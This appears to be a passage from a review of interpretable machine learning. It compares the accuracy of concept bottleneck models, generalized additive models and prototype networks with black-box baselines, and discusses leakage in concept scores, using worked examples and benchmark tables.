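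A small example shows why this doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose a network has two features, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, and scores a class as 3z₁ − z₂ = 5. Define two concept scores, c₁ = z₁ + z₂ = 3 and c₂ = z₁ − z₂ = 1. The class score is then c₁ + 2c₂ = 5, and the two formulas agree for every input. A person can now read the decision as c₁ plus twice c₂, and can change either concept score to see how the class score changes.

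The method guarantees zero loss whatever the concepts are named, so the evidence that matters is how closely each score tracks the concept it is named after. The paper reports explanations comparable to those of other bottlenecks.

### Bottlenecks for text

The same approach works for language models that classify text. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) generated between 208 and 476 concepts for each of four tasks: judging whether film reviews and Yelp reviews are positive, and sorting news articles and encyclopedia entries by topic. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), a plain bottleneck built on GPT-2 lost 2.9, 4.2, 5.0 and 0.8 points of accuracy on the four tasks compared with an ordinary fine-tuned model.

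Correcting the concept labels reduced these losses to 0.8, 0.4 and 1.9 points, and left the bottleneck 0.1 points ahead on the encyclopedia entries. During training, the correction sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text. This removes mistakes such as a high score for "great acting" on a negative review. But it also adds information about the correct class to the concept labels, so the concept layer may learn to predict the class directly.

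With the larger model Gemma 2, the corrected bottleneck was within 0.7 points of the ordinary model on three tasks and 2.3 points ahead on Yelp reviews. The ordinary Gemma model scored 96.3% on Yelp, below the 97.6% of the much smaller GPT-2, so its fine-tuning had probably gone badly and the bottleneck's lead is doubtful.

AnyBottle also transfers to text. With about 94 concepts for news topics and 100 for the roles of sentences in medical abstracts, its accuracy was at most 0.2 points below that of a trained teacher. Its accuracy depends heavily on the teacher. When the teacher was a language model not trained on the news task and scored about 70%, AnyBottle also scored about 70%, although a linear probe on the autoencoder's features reached 88%.

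### The costs side by side

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) uses text as the bottleneck. The model describes each photograph in several captions, removes the class names, and classifies the photograph from the captions alone. It is 76.9% accurate on the birds, but without an unconstrained classifier on the same encoder for comparison, we can't tell how much the captions reduce accuracy.

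Each row of the table below compares a bottleneck with a baseline on the same encoder, so the table omits the caption model. A negative gap means the bottleneck was more accurate.

| Method | Dataset | Baseline | Bottleneck | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, 170 concepts | CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 18.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM, 527 concepts | CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 60.0% | 10.1 |
| The same with a side channel | CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 1.0 |
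| Label-free CBM | Birds | 67.4% | 58.6% | 8.8 |
| LaBo | Birds | 67.4% | 66.8% | 0.6 |
| VLG-CBM | Birds | 67.4% | 68.0% | −0.6 |
| PS-CBM | Birds | 67.4% | 70.1% | −2.7 |
| Label-free CBM | ImageNet | 72.6% | 67.5% | 5.1 |
| LaBo | ImageNet | 72.6% | 72.1% | 0.5 |
| VLG-CBM | ImageNet | 72.6% | 65.7% | 6.9 |
| PS-CBM | ImageNet | 72.6% | 74.0% | −1.4 |
| M-CBM, about five concepts per decision | Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 3.0 |
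| M-CBM, about five concepts per decision | ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 4.0 |
| CBM-Suite without distillation | ImageNet100 | 91.3% | 82.3% | 9.0 |
| CBM-Suite | ImageNet100 | 91.3% | 85.5% | 5.8 |
| CBM-Suite, strongest encoder | ImageNet100 | 96.6% | 96.1% | 0.4 |
| CBM-Suite without distillation | Places365 | 47.3% | 33.6% | 13.7 |
| CBM-Suite | Places365 | 47.3% | 35.4% | 11.9 |
| Text bottleneck on GPT-2 | News topics | 94.5% | 89.5% | 5.0 |
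| The same with corrected labels | News topics | 94.5% | 92.6% | 1.9 |
| AnyBottle | News topics | 90.5% | 90.4% | 0.2 |

The engineering view explains much of this variation. Replacing Label-free CBM with LaBo reduced the accuracy loss on the bird dataset by more than 8 points, using the same encoder. Much of the loss reported for early bottlenecks built without hand labels was therefore avoidable.

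These remedies work better on some datasets than others. VLG-CBM beat the probe on the bird dataset but lost 6.9 points on ImageNet. Distillation still left an accuracy gap of nearly 12 points on Places365, possibly because the differences between similar scenes are harder to list than the parts of a bird.

Several of the smallest gaps also come from methods that pass on much more information than a short list of yes-or-no answers. LaBo uses thousands of scores, and the post-hoc model gets within a point of its baseline only with a side channel. AnyBottle is the main exception, with a small gap and a short list of concepts, but those concepts are continuous activations whose names nobody has verified.

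## The case that no accuracy need be lost

Distillation and many of the newer concept bottlenecks treat a black box's accuracy as a target that a readable model has to catch up with. Rudin doubts that there is usually a gap to close, and calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She makes this claim mainly about tables of data whose columns already mean something. Once someone has prepared such data well, she argues, neural networks and boosted trees often predict no better than a short list of rules. (Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors that the earlier ones left.)

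One of her examples is COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model that needs only age, sex and number of past offenses. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar true positive and false positive rates.

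COMPAS is a weak baseline because experts designed it by hand from surveys. But Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods also predict reoffending about as well as interpretable ones. A long questionnaire has another drawback that would not show up in a test on clean data. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of COMPAS questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error.

Rudin's second argument is that people can improve a model they can read. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid from records dating back to the 1890s, including free-text repair tickets. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were simple ones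 with meaningful inputs.

This is a good reason to build an interpretable model but a weaker reason to deploy one, because the team could also train a black box on the cleaned data, and it might benefit just as much.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin also offers a technical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. The Rashomon set is the collection of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. If f* is the best model and ε is a small tolerance, it contains every model f for which

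error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Rudin's argument, which she develops more formally with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, starts from the fact that a finite dataset doesn't determine one best model, since many models with different predictions may fit it almost equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, simpler functions can probably approximate some of its members closely, so the set probably contains simple models too. As evidence that such sets are often large, Rudin points out that random forests, neural networks and other very different methods often perform similarly on the same data.

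The chance that the Rashomon set contains a simple model depends heavily on the size of the set. Suppose 500 simple models are scattered at random among all possible models. If 1% of all models are in the Rashomon set, the chance that it contains at least one simple model is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If only one model in 100,000 is in the set, the chance is 0.5%.

But simple models aren't necessarily scattered at random, and sometimes all of them are inaccurate. Suppose a disease occurs when exactly one of two biomarkers is high, and the four combinations of high and low are equally common. A model that adds a score for each biomarker and predicts disease when the total is above a cutoff can get at most three of the four combinations right. The totals for "both high" and "both low" add up to the same number as the totals for the two mixed combinations, so the mixed totals can't both be above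 the cutoff while the other two are below it. This model is at most 75% accurate, while one that considers the biomarkers together can reach 100%.

The argument therefore shows that an accurate simple model may exist, and is likely to when the Rashomon set is large and varied, but not that one always does. If the tolerance ε is set at two points, a simple model in the set may still be two points less accurate than the best model.

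Finding the model is a separate problem. CORELS minimizes

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Searches like this can take very long in the worst case, so failing to find a good simple model doesn't prove that none exists.

Researchers may also be looking at the wrong kind of simple models. In *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, Upadhya and Cohen (2025) let each test in a decision tree use a curve instead of a single cutoff. On a small artificial dataset, their tree needed two tests, while an ordinary tree needed six. Across real datasets, their trees were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones, which supports Rudin's complaint about treating the 1984 algorithm CART as the best that interpretable models can do.

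Rudin proposes requiring organizations that sell black boxes for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. That would settle case by case whether using an interpretable model means losing accuracy.

### Adding up curves

The interpretable models that come closest to black boxes on tables are usually generalized additive models, here trained directly on the data and not by distillation. With m inputs, the prediction ŷ satisfies

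g(ŷ) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

where β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve that people can plot. When the model predicts an amount, g leaves ŷ unchanged. When it predicts a probability, g converts ŷ to log-odds. A model with pairwise terms also adds functions fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of inputs, and people can view each of these as a heatmap.

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals at 8 a.m. on a cold day off. It starts from an average of 190 rentals per hour, adds 150 for the hour, subtracts 60 for the cold and subtracts 10 for the day off, which gives 270. That is probably far too high, because the 150 reflects commuters and few people commute on a day off. The model has only one curve for the hour, so it adds 150 at 8 a.m. on every type of day. A pairwise term for hour and type of day could subtract another 200, which gives 70.

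Adding pairwise terms makes a large difference on real rental data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the most widely used modern additive model. EBM repeatedly fits small trees to one input at a time, and the trees for each input add up to its curve. Its typical error on the rentals was 99.8 bicycles per hour without pairwise terms and 49.4 with them. Pairwise terms barely changed the result on census data, where the task is to predict whether a person's income is high.

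Pairwise terms make the model harder to read. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a pairwise model of the rental data splits the effect of the hour across one curve and seven heatmaps. The paper's alternative has one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. It closed 83% of the gap between the model without pairwise terms and the model with them. Koike's model keeps the pairs but allows only 15 simple terms, each with a single peak or valley, and had an error of 66.0. Even among additive models, then, a more readable model can be less accurate.

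### Additive models against boosted trees

Claims that simple models do nearly as well as complex ones are not new. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. A model with 90% of the predictive power can still be noticeably less accurate. If guessing is wrong 50% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of the complex model's improvement over guessing is wrong 14% of the time.

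In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This means that interpretable models are not always less accurate, but they could still be slightly less accurate on many datasets.

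*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) reports results for individual datasets, averaged over 1,000 random train-test splits. The table shows the AUC results, multiplied by 100. The EBM had no pairwise terms.

| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | XGBoost | EBM's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 83.6 | 85.5 | 86.6 | 1.1 |
| Breast cancer | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 0.1 |
| Heart disease | 86.5 | 89.5 | 90.8 | 1.3 |
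| German credit | 75.8 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 2.3 |
| Census income | 90.3 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 0.7 |
| Bank marketing | 78.4 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 1.4 |

EBM trailed XGBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, by 1.2 points on average and 2.3 points at worst. Logistic regression, which fits a straight line to each input where EBM fits a curve, trailed XGBoost by 3.3 points on average. Using curves therefore closed about two thirds of the gap, and adding pairwise terms might have closed some of the rest.

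A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a compact classifier built from short patterns and pairs of inputs. Across 24 real and 16 artificial datasets, its average AUC was within 1.4 points of tuned boosted trees, and it had roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts to inspect. EBM was slightly more accurate, so its average loss was probably smaller, but EBM was also much larger.

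EBM does worse in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. With tuning and averaging of several models, EBM scored 1292 and LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, scored 1532. Given that 240-point difference, we would expect EBM to beat LightGBM on only about one dataset in five.

A model can lose on most datasets by a small margin each time, so the two benchmarks are easier to reconcile than they first appear. *TabArena* also reports how much lower the best method's error is on each dataset than a given method's error. The difference averaged 14.4% for EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. If the best method had an error of 0.100, those percentages would correspond to errors of about 0.117 for EBM and 0.109 for LightGBM.

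Boosted trees are also no longer the most accurate black boxes for many tabular datasets. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data, on 49 classification datasets. TabPFN averaged 85.4 and XGBoost 82.8, a lead of 2.6 points with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 4.7. An interpretable model that only tied with XGBoost on those datasets would therefore trail TabPFN.

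### When additive models fall further behind

The largest body of evidence comes from *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), which reviewed 143 papers with results on 430 datasets. Neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets with more examples and more inputs, although this advantage shrank over time.

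But most of these comparisons were on small problems. The median dataset had 1,400 examples and seven inputs. Where papers reported the number of hidden layers, the network had only one for 70% of the datasets. The review supports using an additive model for a small scientific or medical dataset, but provides much less evidence about a bank with millions of records and a modern network.

Predicting amounts seems to be harder for additive models than sorting cases into classes. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) introduces MJBoost, a model that can represent three or more inputs acting together. The noise of an aircraft wing section, for example, depends jointly on the frequency of the sound, the angle of the wing and the thickness of the layer of slow air on its surface. On 35 tasks that required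 predicting an amount, MJBoost was clearly more accurate than EBM on 21 and less accurate on 2, and its error was on average 29.1% lower. On 32 two-class tasks, the two models were about equally accurate.

MJBoost remains mostly readable. On the median task, single-input and pairwise effects accounted for 99.2% of the variation in its predictions. The remaining effects, which involve three or more inputs, can still matter when a model is very accurate. If a model leaves 1% of the variation in the outcome unexplained, dropping effects that explain another 0.8% would raise this to 1.8%, and the typical error would grow by about a third, since √1.8 ≈ 1.34. Users can measure how large these effects are, but can't plot them as easily as single-input effects, which can be shown as curves, or pairwise effects, which can be shown as heatmaps.

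*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found a similar difference between predicting amounts and classification. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were usually best at predicting amounts. No method consistently led in classification, and the properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which would do best. Finding out whether interpretability reduces accuracy on a particular classification task therefore requires trying several interpretable models.

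### Equal decisions with different scores

Classification accuracy can hide differences between models, because many different scores lead to the same yes-or-no decision. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) analyzes this for networks with a single hidden layer. A decision tree divides the space of inputs into boxes, and its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edges of some of them. Kumar asks how complex a network must be to match those jumps.

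The complexity measure for such a function f with one input is ∫|f″(x)| dx, the total amount by which its slope changes. If a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width ε replaces the jump, the slope changes from 0 to 1/ε and back to 0, so the complexity is 2/ε. This is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 200 for a width of 0.01. The complexity of a true jump is infinite, and Kumar proves the same for trees with any number of inputs.

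Matching only the tree's decisions is much easier than matching its scores. Kumar constructs a smooth score of finite complexity that reaches 1 everywhere inside a box and stays below 1 outside it. With a cutoff of 1, it gives the same decision as the tree for every input, even though its scores differ from the tree's.

Two models with identical accuracy can still give different scores, which matters when the scores are used directly, as when a bank sets interest rates by predicted risk. In such cases, a claim that an interpretable model loses nothing should also cover the quality of its scores. Kumar's result limits how simply a shallow network can copy a tree, and the experiments use artificial boxes, so it doesn't refute Rudin or show that a tree trained on real data must be less accurate.

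### Photographs and prototypes

Photographs are a harder case for Rudin because a pixel may show a wing in one photograph and sky in the next, whereas age means the same thing for every patient. She accepts that a short rule about pixels makes no sense. She argues that an interpretable image model should instead reason as experts do when they point to part of a picture and compare it with something familiar.

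Prototype networks, which she developed with Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and others, add a special layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, the layer selects parts of training photographs as prototypes for each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. For a new photograph, the network finds the parts most similar to each prototype and computes a weighted sum:

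score for a species = Σⱼ (weight of prototype j) × (similarity to prototype j)

The user sees the matching parts side by side, along with their weights. These comparisons are the last step of the computation, not an explanation added afterwards.

Rudin says that prototype networks have been "approximately as accurate" as the networks they came from, which leaves room for a loss. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin wrote with several colleagues, makes the stronger claim that many interpretable image models do not sacrifice accuracy. But its examples include Koh's concept bottleneck, which lost 2.4 points on the CUB bird dataset. For photographs, then, this evidence supports only the weaker claim that the loss can be small.

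A prototype network also learns its own measure of similarity. A birder can see that the model matched a bird's throat to a sparrow's throat, but can't tell whether the match was based on color, texture or lighting.

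## Does the accuracy come from the concepts?

The scores in a concept bottleneck have names that people understand, but a score can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the encoder scores "red wing" at 0.83 for one and 0.91 for the other. A user correctly reads both scores as "yes". The label predictor can still separate the species with a threshold of 0.87, so its accuracy comes from a difference that means nothing to the user.

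Researchers call it leakage when a concept score carries information about the label beyond whether the named concept is present. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose a birder looks at a bird of the first species, agrees that its wing is red and sets the score to 1. This is above 0.87, so the model switches to the wrong species.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade, which describes how aggressive the tumor looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Training may cause the model to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's hidden estimate of whether the cancer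 has spread.

### Two forms of leakage and how to measure them

In the definitions, cᵢ is the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ is the model's score for that concept, and y is the label. The definitions also use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, in bits, and the mutual information I(a; y) is the amount by which learning the value of a reduces that uncertainty.

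Concepts-task leakage is extra information about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

A useful concept should reduce our uncertainty about the label, so the formula subtracts the reduction we would get from the true concept. Suppose there are four equally common species, two of them with red wings. The uncertainty about the species is 2 bits, and knowing whether the wing is red removes 1 bit. If the red-wing score takes a different value for each species, knowing the score removes both bits, and the leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

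Interconcept leakage is extra information that the scores carry about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

This measure is above zero if the red-wing score is higher for birds with curved beaks even though wing color and beak shape are unrelated in the data. Parisini and colleagues usually find concepts-task leakage to be the larger problem, because it directly raises task accuracy.

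Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, treat all the scores together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is the information the scores add for someone who already knows the true value of every concept. In the four-species example it is 1 bit. The measures differ when the red-wing score reveals beak shape and beak shape is also one of the listed concepts. The first formula can count this as leakage about the label, but Makonnen's doesn't, because the true concepts already include beak shape.

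Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores. On artificial data, their estimate generally fell as they added less leakage. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so small values are hard to trust.

### The first evidence

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported early evidence of leakage in x-ray models whose bottleneck had only one concept. When trained jointly, these models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 on the severity grade, depending on the concept, while predictors given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so removing nine of them made little difference.

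The paper suggested that training the encoder separately from the label predictor would avoid the problem, since the encoder would then not be trained to predict the label. But its results hint that this isn't quite enough, because the sequential models had slightly lower errors than the predictors with the true concept on nine of the ten concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed the effect more clearly in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", then froze it and trained a label predictor to tell odd from even using only the two scores. Since no digit was a 4 or a 5, the concepts couldn't help and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

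The probability of the concept "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits. It therefore varies with how much a digit looks like a 4, even among images that contain no 4s. These scores had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone is enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

In another test, each example had three independent hidden numbers, and the label was whether at least two were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck with concepts for only two of the numbers. When exactly one of those two is positive, the label depends on the third, so a predictor that knows only those two concepts can't exceed an AUC of 0.875. The bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted whether the third number was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75.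 Adding an unnamed unit to hold the missing concept didn't stop the leakage.

### Accuracy that survives a poor concept list

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training loss, which rewards a unit for encoding its concept but doesn't penalize it for encoding anything else. A unit could even encode the entire image without being penalized.

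They tested this with concept lists that leave out information needed for the task. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, two sets of images of simple objects, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts covered other properties such as color and size. For photographs, they kept 64 of 143 concepts on CIFAR-10, 12 of 27 attribute groups on the birds, and 20 of 85 attributes on a set of animals.

The table gives task accuracy. The yes-or-no model passes on only whether each concept is present. The strict model adds a penalty when a unit carries information beyond its concept, and the table shows its accuracy with that penalty at the highest setting.

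| Task | Ordinary network | Standard bottleneck | Yes-or-no bottleneck | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, shape | 100.0% | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, shape | 100.0% | 100.0% | 29.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 77.4% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

On the pictures of objects, the concepts alone support an accuracy of 24% to 30%, but the standard bottleneck reaches almost 100%, so about 70 points or more must come from information outside the concepts. On the photographs, even with more than half of the concepts missing, the standard bottleneck was within half a point of the ordinary network or ahead of it. A small loss in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a concept list is complete.

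The need for accuracy doesn't explain all of the extra information, because the standard bottleneck's units also reduced uncertainty about properties irrelevant to the task, such as an object's vertical position, by 7% on MPI3D and 21% on Shapes3D. Neural networks keep much of the information in an image unless something forces them to discard it.

The usual test scores can't detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on Shapes3D, differing only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. Both predicted the concepts and the labels perfectly. When every predicted concept was replaced with its true value, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on the true concepts, and the other did 67 points worse.

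Their leakage scores did separate the two models. Across several bottlenecks trained on the birds, the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones correlated with concepts-task leakage at 0.72 and with interconcept leakage at 0.67. The correlations were weaker on photographs of skin lesions, at 0.49 and 0.41. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but never removed it.

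A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model's accuracy comes from its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both scores for four kinds of concept model, using one training run of each. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which passes on a vector for each concept, and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model's concept scores contained little extra information because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

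### Why two linear layers amount to one

Many recent bottlenecks start from a frozen network and add two linear layers. If z is the network's feature vector, the first layer multiplies it by a matrix W_c to get concept scores, and the second multiplies those scores by W_f to get class scores:

W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z = Wz

The result is a single linear classifier on the original features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. The model still shows the concepts, but they need not affect which answers it can give.

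Suppose a network has two features and the best score for a class is 3z₁ − z₂. Someone adds two concepts with arbitrary directions, "emperor" = 2z₁ + z₂ and "magistrate" = z₁ + z₂. The last layer can then compute

4 × "emperor" − 5 × "magistrate" = 3z₁ − z₂

The class could be "goldfish", and the model would be exactly as accurate as before.

A linear concept layer with fewer concepts than features restricts the model because it loses some of the information in the features. *VLG-CBM* (2024) analyzes concept layers with random weights, so the meaning of the concepts plays no part. It finds that the expected error in reproducing a linear classifier falls steadily as the number of concepts grows, and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as features.

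In March 2026, Tapli and colleagues tested the problem directly on ImageNet100 with two lists of irrelevant concepts, one of 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and one of words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "mancipatio". Linear bottlenecks were more than 85% accurate with either list, against 91.3% for a linear probe. The network has 2,048 features, fewer than the 2,500 random strings, so in theory a linear bottleneck could match the probe. The remaining gap may come from the penalty that keeps the final weights sparse.

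They then put a nonlinear step inside the concept encoder, so that the two layers no longer collapsed into one, and trained the last layer to imitate the probe. This model reached 85.5% with sensible concepts and about 25 points less with random strings. The concept list now mattered, but the nonlinear step also reduced accuracy. Without the imitation training, a linear bottleneck with sensible concepts scored 88.0%, 3.3 points below the probe, while a nonlinear one scored 9.0 points below it. Much of the linear model's advantage probably came from being able to classify images without relying on what the concepts mean.

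The nonlinear model that imitated the probe still had an accuracy of about 60% with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing. A vision-language model computed its training targets, which were the similarities between each photograph and each string. Even a meaningless string's similarity to a photograph depends on the photograph, and 2,500 such numbers describe the image in some detail.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why a fairly short list of random concepts can work. A network may have thousands of features that vary together in only a few independent ways. If the features lie in a flat space of m dimensions, a label predictor can reconstruct them exactly from m random concepts. This holds even if the concept scores pass through a curve such as tanh, because the label predictor can reverse it. Nonlinearity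 therefore prevents this reconstruction only if it discards information.

Given these results, some of the gain from longer concept lists could come from having more numbers, whatever their names. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced 170 concepts with 527, their linear bottleneck recovered 8 of the 18 points it had lost on CIFAR-100. A comparison with 527 random concepts would show how much of that gain depended on which concepts they chose.

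With a linear layer, the "whiskers" score may still track whiskers well, but the model's accuracy is no evidence that it does. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore check the scores themselves and describe two ways they can fail. An encoder that learns "striped" from one collection of photographs may misjudge stripes in another collection where they look different. An encoder that learns from a vision-language model's labels also copies that model's consistent mistakes, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. Random mistakes do less harm because they tend to cancel out.

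Ordinary concept accuracy can hide such failures because most concepts are absent from most images. Suppose an image contains 10 of 100 concepts, and a model marks 10 as present but gets only three of those right. It has wrongly marked seven concepts and missed seven others, so its concept accuracy is 86%, although 70% of the concepts in its explanation are wrong. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, therefore measure precision, the share of concepts marked as present that really are. They find that bottlenecks designed to use few concepts often reach high accuracy by giving up precision.

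### The bird benchmark

Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of the bird benchmark in October 2026 that examines two possible failures. The label predictor may use information that isn't in the displayed scores, or the scores may depend on evidence that has little to do with the named attribute.

Most concept bottleneck models train on species-level attribute labels, which agree with the crowdworkers' per-image annotations on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Keeping only the annotations that workers marked as definite raises agreement to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreements. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the species-level label marks as absent.

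A model that described every photograph exactly as the workers did would therefore score about 82% on the species-level labels. The bottlenecks in the audit scored about 95%, so they must often predict what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible in the photograph.

The classifier that identified 37.5% of the birds from the per-image attributes alone was a small neural network, and boosted trees did almost as well. Saralajew and colleagues treat this figure as a reference level rather than an upper limit, because a model that sees the photograph could use the attributes faithfully and still be more accurate.

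### What the displayed scores contain

Saralajew and colleagues tested whether a standard joint bottleneck and a concept embedding model rely on their displayed scores. They trained linear probes to predict the species from those scores, and others to predict it from the same scores rounded to yes or no.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on yes-or-no answers |
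|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model, species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Standard bottleneck, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

The concept embedding model was 7.2 points more accurate than the probe on its scores when the model was trained on species-level labels, and 15.3 points more accurate when it was trained on per-image labels. A probe on its internal vectors recovered most or all of the difference, so the missing information is in the vectors, which users don't see. The standard bottleneck's gaps were smaller, at 3.6 and 1.0 points, and may partly reflect differences in how the probe and the model's label predictor learned.

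With species-level labels, rounding the scores made almost no difference, so the kind of leakage seen in the 0.83-versus-0.91 comparison explains little of the accuracy on the usual bird benchmark. The yes-or-no answers identify most species because the encoder learned one fixed pattern of answers for each species. This may also be why the yes-or-no and strict bottlenecks of Almudévar and colleagues lost so little accuracy on the birds. Their concept accuracy was about 96%, which is typical of training on species-level labels.

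Rounding mattered more with per-image labels, lowering the accuracy of the standard bottleneck by 5 points and that of the concept embedding model by 13. Training on these labels also reduced the standard bottleneck's accuracy by 14 points, so part of its usual accuracy depends on labels that describe the species rather than the bird in the photograph.

### Reading an attribute from a small patch

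The audit then examined how information about the species gets into the scores. An ordinary image network can use the whole photograph, including the head and the background, to score "red wing". Saralajew and colleagues replaced it with networks that score each attribute from a single small patch of the 224-pixel-wide image. They trained these networks only on the species-level attributes, then measured how well a linear probe could recover the species from the scores.

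| Area available for each score | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Using the largest patch instead of the whole image lowered recoverable accuracy by 29 points, to 43%, but lowered attribute accuracy by only 5 points. The 43% is close to what the human annotations support. Most of the species information in the ordinary scores therefore seems to come from outside the patch that best shows the attribute.

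Some of the drop is a loss of legitimate information, because a model can't judge attributes such as a bird's shape or wing pattern from a small patch. The networks also differ in more than the size of their view. The 29-point drop is therefore a rough guide to where the information comes from, not an exact measure of leakage.

Limiting the view doesn't guarantee that each score comes from the right part of the bird. For each score in the 33-pixel model, the researchers found the patch that produced it and checked whether it lay within about 34 pixels of the right part. It did 80% of the time for attributes of the head and bill, 18% for the body, 21% for wings, and 1% for tails. The model often predicted "black tail" from the head, which is the best clue to the species and therefore to every attribute that the species-level labels assign to that species.

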